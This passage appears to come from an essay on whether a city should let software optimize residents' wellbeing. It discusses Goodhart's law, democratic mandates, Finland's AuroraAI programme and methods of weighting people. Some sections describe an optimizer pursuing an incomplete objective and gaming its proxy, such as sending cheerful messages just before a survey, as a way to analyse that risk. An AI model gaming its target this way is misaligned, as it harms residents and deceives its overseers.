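Frey and Stutzer's remedies are in-depth interviews and surveys kept apart from particular policies. A system that optimizes wellbeing every week can use neither, because weekly in-depth interviews would be too expensive and its surveys directly shape policy. Software can look for suspicious patterns of answers, or replace surveys with records of what people do, but people can also change their behavior once they know it affects policy. Continuous automation therefore makes this objection considerably stronger.

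### Goodhart's law and incomplete targets

Both kinds of distortion are examples of Goodhart's law. As Frey and Stutzer state it, any observed statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Suppose that people who attend community events are more satisfied than those who don't. If the city starts paying organisers for attendance, they will offer free food and raffle tickets to draw people in. Attendance will rise, but it will no longer indicate satisfaction as it did before, because people now come for different reasons.

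A target can also fail when everyone is honest if it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes, all of which people value, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that, under conditions they specify, optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

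For example, suppose a city divides ten hours of staff time between a helpline, whose callers it surveys, and home visits, which it doesn't measure. The true benefit is the hours spent on the helpline multiplied by the hours spent on visits, so each service is worth little without the other.

| Hours on helpline (measured) | Hours on home visits (unmeasured) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
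| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 1 |

An optimizer told to improve the helpline benefits residents at first, because the city had neglected the service. After the halfway point, the measured service keeps improving while residents become worse off. A successful trial in the early weeks would therefore be poor evidence that the system was safe to leave running.

The result assumes that the missing attributes matter to people and compete with the measured ones for resources, and that the optimization continues without a stopping point. A system with a small budget might never get far enough to do much damage, and a rule that guaranteed two hours of home visits would limit the loss in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people do better if the machine must take the whole state of the world into account, or if they can revise its objective over time.

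Supporters of life satisfaction can also reply that it leaves out very little, since respondents decide for themselves what to take into account. Frijters and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who asked students to choose between hypothetical options, such as more income or more sleep, and to rate each option for happiness and eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices. Adding the other eleven aspects, including sense of purpose and control over one's life, raised this only to 41 per cent. Hypothetical choices by students are limited evidence, but they suggest that a broad happiness question leaves out much less than a count of helpline calls does.

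This reply supports the annual survey more than a weekly optimizer, which would need quicker proxies that are narrower and more likely to leave something out. Frijters and colleagues also rely on gradual revision of the measure, which in health took twenty years or more, long enough for the city's system to make more than a thousand decisions.

Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" shows both failures. *The Wall Street Journal* described the change in 2021, using leaked internal documents, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. Under the original formula, a like earned a post one point and a substantial comment thirty. Angry arguments produce a lot of comments, and the score did not distinguish them from friendly conversations. Publishers and politicians then adapted. According to one internal report, a Polish party's social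 media team estimated that the change had led it to go from an even balance of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions. The party's estimate closely fits Goodhart's mechanism, though it is not a controlled measurement.

Asking people what they want might give a platform a better target. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter using data from 2023. Compared with a chronological feed, the platform's engagement-based ranking showed participants more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what participants said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it risked reinforcing echo chambers because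 people tended to want posts from their own side. Stated satisfaction was a better proxy than engagement for what each reader wanted, but it omitted contact between people who disagree, which a society might value.

### Maximization treats citizens as sources of data

Frey and Stutzer's best-known complaint is that maximizing happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations". People report a number, and somebody else decides what to do about it. This objection would hold even if every number were accurate, because citizens in a democracy also propose policies, argue about them and change their minds. Stutzer worries that a ranking of projects would make it seem unnecessary for parties and citizens to debate which problems matter most, although that debate is useful.

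Frijters and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the survey question treats people as political agents because it makes each person the judge of her own life, with no expert to overrule her. Fabian and Pykett (2021) answer in *Be Happy* that respondents judge how satisfied they are but never say why. Researchers supply the reasons afterwards by choosing which variables to put in a regression. One analysis of this kind explained only 14 per cent of the variation in adults' life satisfaction, and its equivalent for children explained 3 per cent. If a resident gives her life a 5 because of a dispute with her landlord, researchers using such a model may attribute her answer to her income.

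Fabian and Pykett don't want to ask survey respondents directly for their reasons, because doing so might bias the scores. They recommend a second step: before government acts on any proposal that experts derive from the data, the public deliberates on it. This is a practical compromise for an annual budget, but it would be impossible for a system that makes a new choice every week, unless residents deliberated on the objective and left the individual choices to the software.

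Automation strengthens the objection. Once a model can predict a resident's satisfaction from her use of services, the city has less reason to survey her, and she contributes data without knowing it. Software could also help by summarising thousands of written comments about why people are dissatisfied, and officials would learn more from these summaries than from a regression. But residents would still be informants unless somebody had to answer their comments or they had a vote on what followed.

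### People value how decisions are made

Stutzer traces procedural utility, the value people place on how a decision is made, to needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Someone may accept being outvoted but resent not being allowed to vote. Unlike the previous objection, which concerns citizens' standing, this one concerns their wellbeing, so a consistent maximizer has to take it seriously.

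The evidence most often cited comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons give their citizens different rights to force referendums and propose laws. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, published in 2000, Frey and Stutzer combined interviews with more than 6,000 residents with an index of these rights running from 1 to 6. Holding income, employment and other personal factors constant, they found that one more point on the index was associated with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people giving their lives the highest score. This could mean that direct democracy produces better policies. To separate that explanation from procedural utility, they compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote. Stutzer reports that the association was stronger for citizens, as expected if people gain procedural utility from the right to vote.

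Later work weakened the finding. Cantons differ in language and culture as well as in their constitutions, and the French- and Italian-speaking ones tend to have fewer direct democratic rights. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), David Dorn and colleagues used newer survey data and found no robust relationship after accounting for differences in language and culture. Cantons rarely change their rules much, so there is little variation over time that could settle the question.

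The economist Benjamin Olken studied an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. Villages were randomly assigned to decide through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. Stutzer reports that the two methods led to much the same projects, but that villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more from it and more often considered it fair. Because the assignment was random, culture can't explain the difference. However, the results concern satisfaction with a project rather than with life as a whole, so they don't give procedural utility a value in WELLBYs.

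A defender of maximization could reply that the objective already includes procedural utility: if people dislike having software decide for them, their life satisfaction will fall and the system will register it. But the city's system only compares package X with package Y, and it makes the choice either way, so any resentment of the system lowers both predictions equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Package X adds 0.08 points to the city's average. If living under the optimizer lowered each resident's satisfaction by 0.08 points, the whole gain would disappear, and the system would still correctly rank X above Y. Only a comparison with a similar city that makes these decisions another way could detect the loss.

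Automation therefore makes this objection stronger, and harder to see in the data, for decisions that residents used to make or influence. It changes little where officials already decided without consulting anyone. For example, few residents have ever helped set a bus depot's rota, and they probably wouldn't miss doing so.

### Experts settle a contested idea of the good life

Frijters and colleagues propose one measure for everyone. Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, attribute three assumptions to them: that policy should follow facts about what raises happiness on balance, that policy should be centralized and technocratic, and that the only credible critics are people who don't value happiness. Singh and Alexandrova reject all three. A person can value happiness and still disagree about what it is or who should define it.

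Frey and Stutzer note that some people judge a life by how it feels from moment to moment, others by a considered overall assessment, and a few by how it would look from a deathbed. Each view favours a different survey method, and data can't establish which view is right. Somebody also has to decide, before the calculation begins, whether a court should award less compensation to an accident victim who adapts quickly to an injury, because the score can't determine that.

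Fabian and colleagues trace the problem to what they call the social planner perspective, which treats the analyst as an impartial observer outside society. In this tradition, experts supply the facts and politicians the values. But "wellbeing" both describes a life and evaluates it, so an expert who defines the word has already made a value judgement.

The evidence is also less settled than a ranking of policies would suggest. Stutzer cites an American study in which higher cigarette taxes made likely smokers happier, and a European study he co-wrote in which higher taxes lowered life satisfaction. Two studies of the same British reform reached opposite conclusions about how keeping pupils in school for an extra year affected their life satisfaction. Frijters and colleagues included only the negative result in their table of key findings. Bennett School's *Respecting the subject in subjective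 wellbeing public policy* (2021) adds that education predicts life satisfaction poorly between individuals but strongly between local areas. Research with Indigenous Australians found that people cared about the health of their local fishing spots, a concern the wellbeing literature does not mention.

Frijters and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They present life satisfaction as the best current measure and want rivals to challenge it. They also think that citizens should broadly agree that government exists for their combined wellbeing, and that officials may then pursue the provisional measure. The health service already spends money according to an imperfect measure of health, and its choices would be no less contestable if it measured nothing. Their critics accept some of this. The Bennett School summary acknowledges that the planner's approach encourages officials to assess what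 policies achieve, which helps voters hold them to account. It considers the approach suitable for national statistics and central finance, but prefers involving citizens in local government and service delivery.

By that division, the city's weekly packages are poorly suited to rule by experts because they are local services. Automation does not change the disagreement about the good life, but it affects who settles it. An engineer who picks missed appointments or complaints as the proxy in effect defines wellbeing for the whole city, perhaps without any economist, let alone a voter, having discussed the choice.

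Automation could also allow more than one definition of wellbeing. Fabian and colleagues observe that local measures make it hard for a treasury to compare projects, which is one reason officials prefer a standard measure. Software can run a separate target for each neighbourhood at little extra cost, including one that counts fishing spots. The city would then lose its single score and need another way to divide money between neighbourhoods that had chosen different targets, which is a political decision of the kind councils already make.

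## A democratic mandate for the target

An optimizer needs a definition of wellbeing before it can run, so the city's council would first have to choose among the rival definitions. A *mandate* is authority that a democratic body gives someone to pursue a stated target by stated means. Mandates for human officials can be fairly loose, because an official who is unsure what the council meant can go back and ask. Where a mandate is unclear, an optimizer follows whatever its engineers wrote, and acts on it every week.

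For the city's system, a mandate would have to settle six things:

| Item | What "improve wellbeing" leaves open | Wording the council might adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Life satisfaction, health, mood or an index of several things | The mean answer to the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction question, with weights that the council has voted on |
| Population | Residents, taxpayers, commuters, children | All residents, with a separate measure for children |
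| Time horizon | Next week or the next generation | Gains over the next two years |
| Levers | Budgets, queues, prices, messages | The choice among approved service packages, and nothing else |
| Responsible official | The contractor, the data team or nobody | The director of services, who answers to the council for the results |
| Expiry | Never | The end of the council's term, unless it votes again |

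An instruction to "improve wellbeing" leaves open questions such as the time horizon and whose wellbeing counts, and the answers can reverse the system's choices. Suppose package X produces 8,000 WELLBYs in the first year and none after that, while package Y produces 6,000 in each of two years. X wins over one year, but Y wins over two, by 12,000 to 8,000. Now suppose X also involves road closures that reduce the wellbeing of 30,000 commuters by 0.10 points each for a year. X still wins over one year if only residents count, but including commuters lowers its total to 5,000, so Y wins. An engineer who sets the horizon to twelve months because the survey is annual has therefore decided, probably without noticing, which group gets the money.

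The levers also matter, because a target alone does not rule out methods the council never intended. A council that votes for higher life satisfaction is probably thinking of clinics and parks, but the software might raise scores more easily by sending residents cheerful messages just before the survey.

The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats every AI system used in civic life as public policy written into a learning tool. Such a tool follows a cost function, which corresponds to the optimizer's objective. The essay's example is software that predicts who will succeed as a teacher. Somebody has to decide how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject to avoid recommending a bad one. Whoever decides that is setting hiring policy, whether they are a school board or a programmer.

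### Why choosing the ends is a democratic task

*Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson's book about government agencies, gives the fullest argument for keeping such choices under democratic control. Legislatures hand agencies vague or conflicting aims, which the agencies must make more specific before they can act. Richardson argues that making an aim specific changes what the agency is pursuing, so it isn't a search for the best means to a fixed end. Several incompatible versions of the aim may all fit the words of the law. If officials alone choose among them, citizens live under ends that no fair public process selected, which Richardson regards as a form of domination even when the officials mean well.

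Richardson also argues that people revise their ends when they see what achieving them would involve. If the council adopted life satisfaction as its target and then learned that the cheapest way to raise it was to close a museum that few people visit, some councillors might conclude that they never meant life satisfaction to be the whole aim. An optimizer with a fixed target would close the museum. Richardson criticizes cost-benefit analysis for a similar reason, because it requires values to be assigned to everything before the reasoning begins.

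No law can specify everything, and a council that debated every parameter would never finish. Richardson accepts this and lets agencies do much of the specifying, as long as they do it through public reasoning in which citizens can take part. A workable rule for the optimizer might require the engineers to return to the council whenever another reasonable setting would change which residents gain. They would have to bring back the twelve-month horizon, but not most of the code. The rule could still raise more questions than a part-time council can handle, which would be a reason to let the system control fewer things.

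### The case for delegation

Democracies hand some important decisions to people whom voters can't remove, and central banks are the usual example. In Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent and restates it at least once a year, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor. Elected politicians choose the goal and leave unelected experts to decide how to reach it, an arrangement that covers most of the items in the table.

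Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, worked out when this is acceptable in *Unelected Power* (2018). His main conditions are that:

- the legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it;
- society's preferences about the goal are reasonably settled;
- elected politicians would have trouble sticking to the goal themselves;
- the agency's instruments can be expected to work;
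- the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or about society's values.

Wellbeing does better on this list than one might expect. A legislature can set a target for average life satisfaction and track it. There is also a commitment problem, because politicians have as much reason to favour spending that cheers people up by polling day over spending that helps children in twenty years as they have to keep interest rates low before an election. If the World Wellbeing Movement is right that higher wellbeing wins votes, the temptation is strong, and an independent body with a long horizon could resist it.

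The other conditions are much harder to meet. Almost everyone dislikes high inflation, whereas people who agree that wellbeing matters disagree about what it is. Central bankers have decades of evidence about what interest rates do, though they still argue over it. The evidence on life satisfaction is thinner, and studies of even a cigarette tax have produced opposite results. Distribution is the biggest obstacle, because choosing between X and Y means choosing who benefits.

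A defender of delegation can answer that central banks redistribute too. Low interest rates help borrowers at the expense of savers, and the asset purchases that followed the 2008 financial crisis raised the value of what wealthier people already owned. This is a fair criticism of central banks, and it shows that Tucker's last condition is a matter of degree. But a central bank uses a few broad tools on a whole economy, and the effects on particular groups are by-products that a government can offset through taxes. The city's system only decides which residents get which services, so to offset its effects the council would have to make those decisions again itself.

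So the analogy supports delegating narrower tasks. A council could reasonably ask software to reduce missed clinic appointments within a fixed budget for each district. The goal is clear, hardly anyone opposes it, and the council has already divided the money. The case for delegation weakens as the target approaches wellbeing as a whole, because the agency would have to settle questions the legislature had left open.

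### What the Welsh and New Zealand statutes authorize

Two legislatures have put wellbeing into law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which remains in force, sets seven goals, including a prosperous Wales, a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a Wales with a thriving Welsh language. Each public body it covers must set and publish objectives designed to *maximise* its contribution to each goal, and must take all reasonable steps to meet them. Welsh ministers publish about fifty national indicators to measure progress. A Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and can make recommendations, which the bodies may decline for good reason.

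The word "maximise" does not by itself give permission to build an optimizer, because the duty applies to each of seven goals and the Act contains no weights for trading one against another. If package X did more for health and package Y more for equality, a Welsh council could defend either, and it would be responsible for the choice. The Act also requires public bodies to consider the importance of involving the people affected, which would be difficult to do for 52 automated decisions a year.

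New Zealand's Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020 required the government to explain how its wellbeing objectives had guided the Budget, and required the Treasury to report on the state of wellbeing in the country at least every four years. The Act did not define wellbeing, so each government could choose its own objectives. The National-led coalition that took office in 2023 has moved to repeal both requirements, so the amendment is better evidence of what Parliament wanted in 2020 than of settled law.

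Neither statute authorizes anyone to combine the indicators into one score, to let software act on that score, or to gather personal data for the purpose. A minister who cited either statute as a mandate for an optimizer could point to a list of approved topics or a duty to report, but to little else in the table.

### AuroraAI

Finland came closer to using AI to optimize population wellbeing. AuroraAI was a national programme to connect people with services using AI, and its documents named wellbeing as the aim. According to *What we learned from AuroraAI*, a post on the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's website, the programme grew out of a national AI strategy begun in 2017. Civil servants in the Ministry of Finance's government ICT department came up with the idea and pushed it through several changes of cabinet.

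The Finnish Ministry of Finance's *AuroraAI* (2019) sets out a plan that starts from the overall wellbeing of people, companies and society. Two ministry officials, Aleksi Kopponen and Niko Ruostetsaari, signed the foreword. The report promises help with the ageing population, the exclusion of young people and the gap in public finances, and says the next government has a unique opportunity to carry out the plan.

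In its statement, *Lausunto* (2019), the population register agency (Väestörekisterikeskus) called it self-evident that automatically targeting services and advice at people's needs was a desirable goal. The plan assigned the agency much of the building work. CSC, Finland's computing centre for science, supported the human-centred approach but asked for more detail about implementation. It also complained that the text was sometimes unclear about whether "AI" meant machine learning or ordinary programming.

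Prime Minister Sanna Marin's government adopted the idea and promised in its programme to keep developing the AuroraAI network, "making life and business convenient", in a secure and ethically sustainable way. This was a democratic authorization, since the cabinet that approved it depended on an elected parliament. It was still democratic even though civil servants thought of the idea first, as they do with much of what governments adopt. But the cabinet's wording concerned convenience, while the designers were working on something larger.

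The programme's central idea was a "citizen digital twin", a data model of an individual built from personal information held in many places. At an international forum in 2019, its promoters asked, "What if you could consult your digital twin to steer your life?" The system would have compared a person's situation with data on the wider population and then recommended public and private services. *Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022), written partly by ministry and agency staff, explains that it would sort people into clusters by several dimensions of their wellbeing. *Trust in Public Sector AI* (Dan, Kalliokoski and Shahzad, 2024) quotes an official description of wellbeing as the programme's "ultimate goal". One interviewee in that study hoped that services would meet people's needs "maybe even before they realize they have those needs". Slides by Kopponen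 (December 2021) described a dream of a "human-centric and proactive society in 2040".

A promise of convenience covers reminding people that their passports are about to expire, but not sorting the population by wellbeing and steering people towards better lives, as the developers discovered. In *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, Tupasela draws on his time on the programme's ethics board to describe a slide headed "My ideal self", on which the AI would plot a route to a user's goals, such as losing weight, saving money or finishing school. The developers considered rewarding people for progress, then dropped the idea because any reward would commit the state to a view of the good life. They also discussed letting users choose their own goals, which raised the question of whether someone could choose to drink beer on the beach and who would decide if that was acceptable. They abandoned that idea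 too. Richardson's argument predicts this kind of trouble. The designers rightly stopped when they reached a question about ends that nobody with a mandate had answered.

The programme was unusually open to organisations, and by 2019 its network had more than 330 members, including ministries, cities, companies and charities. But Tupasela found it almost invisible to the public, and the programme's independent evaluators agreed that few people outside the core group knew what it did. Wide participation by those who run services may have improved the plan, but it didn't give the people who receive those services any say over the target.

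According to the ministry's final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023), the programme ran from January 2020 to December 2022 and spent €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget. Up to €750,000 more was set aside for maintenance and small improvements in 2023. Officials had reviewed whether the network needed its own law. They thought it probably did not, but that defining it in statute as a recommendation service would be legally safest in the longer term. Such a law would have forced parliament to state the system's purpose. The evaluators judged that the programme had delivered what its founding decision required, but noted that its goals were so general that it was hard to tell whether they had been met.

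The sources disagree about what the AuroraAI programme produced. Ruostetsaari lists a working recommendation engine, a shared interface for connecting services and an account for managing user profiles, and reports that the trials mostly succeeded. FCAI's post describes something much smaller, a plug-in for Zekki, which is a website where young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing. Social workers had compiled most of the advice on the site. In some larger cities AuroraAI added a recommendation, which was always outreach youth work, whatever the user had answered. Tupasela states that the programme never produced an AI system that anyone could test. Dan and colleagues, who conducted most of their interviews in early 2020, write that AuroraAI used an artificial neural network, although the definition they quote from the plan describes a network of linked services.

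Some of these accounts are compatible. An engine can exist as code and still have only one thing to recommend, and a ministry may count software that follows fixed rules as AI when a sociologist would not. But none of the witnesses is fully detached. Ruostetsaari helped write the original plan. Santeri Räisänen, who wrote the FCAI post, studied the programme for his doctorate, and Tupasela was one of his supervisors, so the two most critical accounts are not independent of each other.

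The network's operators announced in October 2023 that they would stop maintaining it and take it offline at the end of the year. At a public panel that November, Tupasela questioned whether the project had needed AI at all and warned that the state should be very careful about nudging people towards good choices. Nina Wessberg, an ethics researcher, raised problems of self-determination and official responsibility. Ruostetsaari replied that such criticism was "dystopian fantasy". He said it was based on early plans and visions, not on the technology eventually developed, which had been an experiment in sparing people from having to go from one service counter to the next. When an audience member asked what the network had cost and achieved, the ministry answered that it had cost €10 million and that the results could be looked up online.

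The reply has some force, since a plug-in that sends every teenager to the same youth service hardly threatens anyone's autonomy. But a democratic body has to give or refuse a mandate before the system exists, when it has only the plans to judge. If critics may not take the plans seriously, they can object only after the money is spent. Räisänen found in *The Façade of Governmental Innovation* that it was also difficult to contest the work from inside the administration, because people at many levels helped keep up an appearance of progress. If parliament had wanted to renew the programme in 2023, it would have had no agreed account of what it was renewing.

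## Who sets the weights, and how

A council can name life satisfaction as the target and still not settle the choice between packages X and Y, because it must also decide how much weight to give each person. These weights are separate from the weights given to parts of life, such as health, income and safety.

When residents rate their life satisfaction, each decides how much the different parts of her own life count. Their ratings can't settle how much weight each person should get relative to others, because nobody has asked them how much their neighbours matter.

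If the city replaces the survey with weekly proxies such as missed appointments, complaints and reported crimes, the engineers again have to weight different parts of life against each other. They can set these weights by judgement or by fitting the proxies to past survey answers.

### The weight on group B

Suppose a WELLBY has a weight of 1 in group A and w in group B. Over a year, package X scores 8,000 and package Y scores 6,000 × w, so Y scores higher when w exceeds 4/3.

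A council that wanted to favour less satisfied residents could make the weights fall as satisfaction rises. Philosophers call the view behind this prioritarianism: a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A simple version uses the two groups' mean satisfaction, 7.5 and 5.0, and a number e for the strength of the priority:

w = (7.5 ÷ 5.0)ᵉ

| Strength of priority (e) | Weight on group B (w) | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
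|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,000 | 6,000 | X |
| 0.5 | about 1.22 | 8,000 | about 7,350 | X |
| about 0.71 | 4/3 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.5 | 8,000 | 9,000 | Y |

Research can improve the estimates of what each package does, but it can't determine what e should be. Two residents could accept every figure about the packages and still disagree about how much priority group B deserves. Their disagreement is political, and choosing the top row of the table means taking a side as much as choosing the bottom row does.

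There is a serious argument that equal weights are the natural default, since any other weights require the city to value some people's happiness more than other people's. But equal weights provide only one kind of equality. The city could instead spend the same amount per resident on each group by running X for four weeks in every five and Y for the fifth. If gains are proportional to time, that would produce 7,600 WELLBYs a year, 400 fewer than running X throughout.

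An optimizer that maximizes a weighted sum would never choose this compromise. With w at 1.33 it buys X every week, and at 1.34 it buys Y every week, so a difference of 0.01 moves a whole year's money from 80,000 people to 20,000 others. Sharing the money would require a constraint, or weights that change as one group catches up with the other.

### Weights set by officials or a legislature

Officials usually choose the weights after reading the research and consulting interested groups. England's official deprivation index uses weights chosen this way for different parts of life. In the 2019 edition, income and employment each made up 22.5 per cent of the score, health and education 13.5 per cent each, and crime 9.3 per cent. Officials justified these weights by citing the academic literature on poverty and the quality of the data. The method costs little and produces a definite answer,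 and anyone can look up the weights. But few residents of areas ranked as deprived could explain why crime counts for less than half as much as income.

The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book let analysts give more weight to an extra pound when it went to a poorer household. The weight was the ratio of median income to the household's income, raised to the power 1.3, so a pound for a household on half the median income counted about 2.5 times as much as a pound for one on the median.

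The formula resembles the one for group B, but its justification does not apply to group B's weights. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A WELLBY already measures the improvement in a person's life, so a council that weights group B's WELLBYs at 1.5 can't justify the weight with evidence that they are bigger. It would have to say that gains for less satisfied people matter more.

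A council is a better body to set the weights than its officials, because voters can remove councillors who get them wrong. But four in five of the city's residents belong to group A. If they vote for their own gain, no candidate who proposes a weight of 1.5 for the minority will win, and a majority will have approved a system that passes over the same minority every week.

### Weights from surveys

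Officials could instead ask people what they value. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), by Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot, is the most developed attempt. The four economists compiled a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing from psychology, philosophy and economics. They then showed about 4,600 Americans pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they preferred. The options in each pair differed in several aspects. For example, one might offer slightly better health and the other slightly more financial security.

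The economists used many such choices to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect matters relative to the others. If respondents are indifferent between two points of health and three points of safety, a point of health has 1.5 times the weight of a point of safety. The change in a person's index is the sum of the changes in each aspect, each multiplied by its weight.

Family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction all received high weights, so the standard survey questions cover only part of what people want. Respondents who chose between national policies instead of options for their own lives gave the most weight to political rights, the morality of others and compassion for the poor. People seem to weigh things differently as citizens and as private individuals, so whoever writes the question influences the answer.

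The choices were hypothetical, and a respondent who has never been seriously ill may misjudge what health is worth. A more basic limitation is that the method builds an index for one person. Averaging everyone's weights treats each respondent's opinion equally, but it doesn't establish how much each person's *wellbeing* should count when people's interests conflict.

The city could ask residents how many WELLBYs in group A it should give up for one in group B. Suppose five residents answer 1, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The mean is 1.34, which puts Y ahead by 8,040 to 8,000. The median is 1.2, which puts X ahead by 8,000 to 7,200. If the last resident exaggerates and says 10, the mean rises to 2.94 while the median stays at 1.2. The median is therefore safer against exaggeration, but someone still has to choose it, and that choice decides who gets the money.

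### Weights learned from people's choices

Most people find it hard to put a number on fairness but can say which of two cases deserves help more. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used such comparisons to design an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff were each assigning more than 100 donations on a busy day, often by convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the food. Sending food to needier places would make volunteers drive further. The researchers state that there is no "right" balance of equity and efficiency that optimization could find.

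They recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers chose the factors that the algorithm could consider, such as distance and local poverty rate, from earlier interviews.
2. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients. Software learned a weight for every factor from these choices, giving a score of the form β₁ × distance + β₂ × poverty rate and so on. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and later picked whichever model represented them better.
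3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and showed staff the result with an explanation.

When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making journeys longer. Participants trusted the result and considered it fair, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions.

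The results are encouraging, but the group was small. Only 15 of the 23 participants finished all the individual sessions, and everyone was white except for one Asian participant. The people who eat the donated food took no part. The researchers explained that these clients rarely know how donations reach them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The researchers planned to find a way to include clients later. The equivalent in the city would be to let the managers of group B's services speak for group B.

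Learned weights also leave open how much each person's model should count. If each model has one vote, eight recipient organisations count for more than three staff members only because the researchers recruited more of them. If the designers weight the stakeholder groups instead, they have to choose those weights themselves.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already applied learned models and voting to dilemmas for driverless cars, and mentions the food project as an application then under way. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained software to find a rule that most people would vote for. Four players each received coins, one of them often more than the others, and could put some into a common fund that grew by a factor of 1.6. The software learned how to divide the fund among the players.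 Its rule compensated players who had started with less, gave little back to those who had kept most of their coins, and beat several standard rules in majority votes.

The make-up of the groups helps explain why that rule was popular. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and three start with 4, and all of them contribute everything. The fund grows from 22 coins to 35.2. Returning it in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 16 coins and the others 6.4 each. An equal split gives everyone 8.8, so the three poorer players will prefer it. In the city the better-off group is the majority, so software trained to win votes there could learn to favour package X.

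In later DeepMind work, Koster and colleagues trained software to share out a common resource so that players would not exhaust it. Another DeepMind team, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), trained a language model to draft group statements from people's written opinions. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. Here, AI has a smaller role, because people still decide what to do with the statement.

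More recent research has not closed the gap between designing a system together and governing it together. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes assembling an AI system from models that different people contribute, which could then vote as the models in Pittsburgh did. The researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally, and emphasise that they did not implement collective governance. They add that a system could weight decisions by each person's contribution. In a city, this would give the least say to residents who use few services or leave little data.

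### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow as proof that no fair way of combining opinions exists. Arrow's result is narrower. Suppose there are at least three options and each person ranks them. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
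- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition. For example, a panel of five residents might rank packages X and Y along with a third package, Z. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Panel members | Ranking | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
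|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | X, Y, Z | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | Y, Z, X | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Package Y wins, but if the city withdraws Z, which nobody ranked first, X beats Y by three votes to two. The result changes even though no panel member has changed her mind about X and Y, so an official who controls the list of options can sometimes control the result.

Every rule that uses only rankings will have some such defect if it has to handle every possible set of opinions. The theorem does not apply when there are only two packages, and a majority vote then meets all three conditions. A majority vote can also set a single number, such as group B's weight. If each resident has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every alternative.

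Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out adding up WELLBYs either, because the total uses the size of each person's gain as well as the order of their preferences. But to add them up, the city must assume that a point means the same for everyone and choose how much each person's points count. Replacing voting with the optimizer because of Arrow's theorem therefore only shifts the disagreement to what the weights should be.

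### Citizens' assemblies and online deliberation

Unlike the methods so far, a citizens' assembly requires people to hear from those who would lose under the weights they prefer. Organisers draw members by lot so that they resemble the population. Experts and interested groups give evidence, which the members discuss for days or months before making recommendations. An assembly in the city might hear from group B's residents and then vote on a weight between 1 and 2.

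*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) notes that often only 100 to 200 people can join an assembly, and that the cost can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. A representative assembly of 100 in the city would also include 80 members of group A, so group B would depend on persuading them.

Online discussion is cheaper and can include far more people. Sitra, a Finnish public fund for work on the country's future, ran one with the technology company Reaktor in September 2025 about AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Summary* of the results, 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 short statements, 169 of which came from participants. People could agree with a statement, disagree with it or skip it. Software then used voting patterns to sort those who had voted often enough into a group of 868 people who were positive about AI and a group of 3,799 who were cautious.

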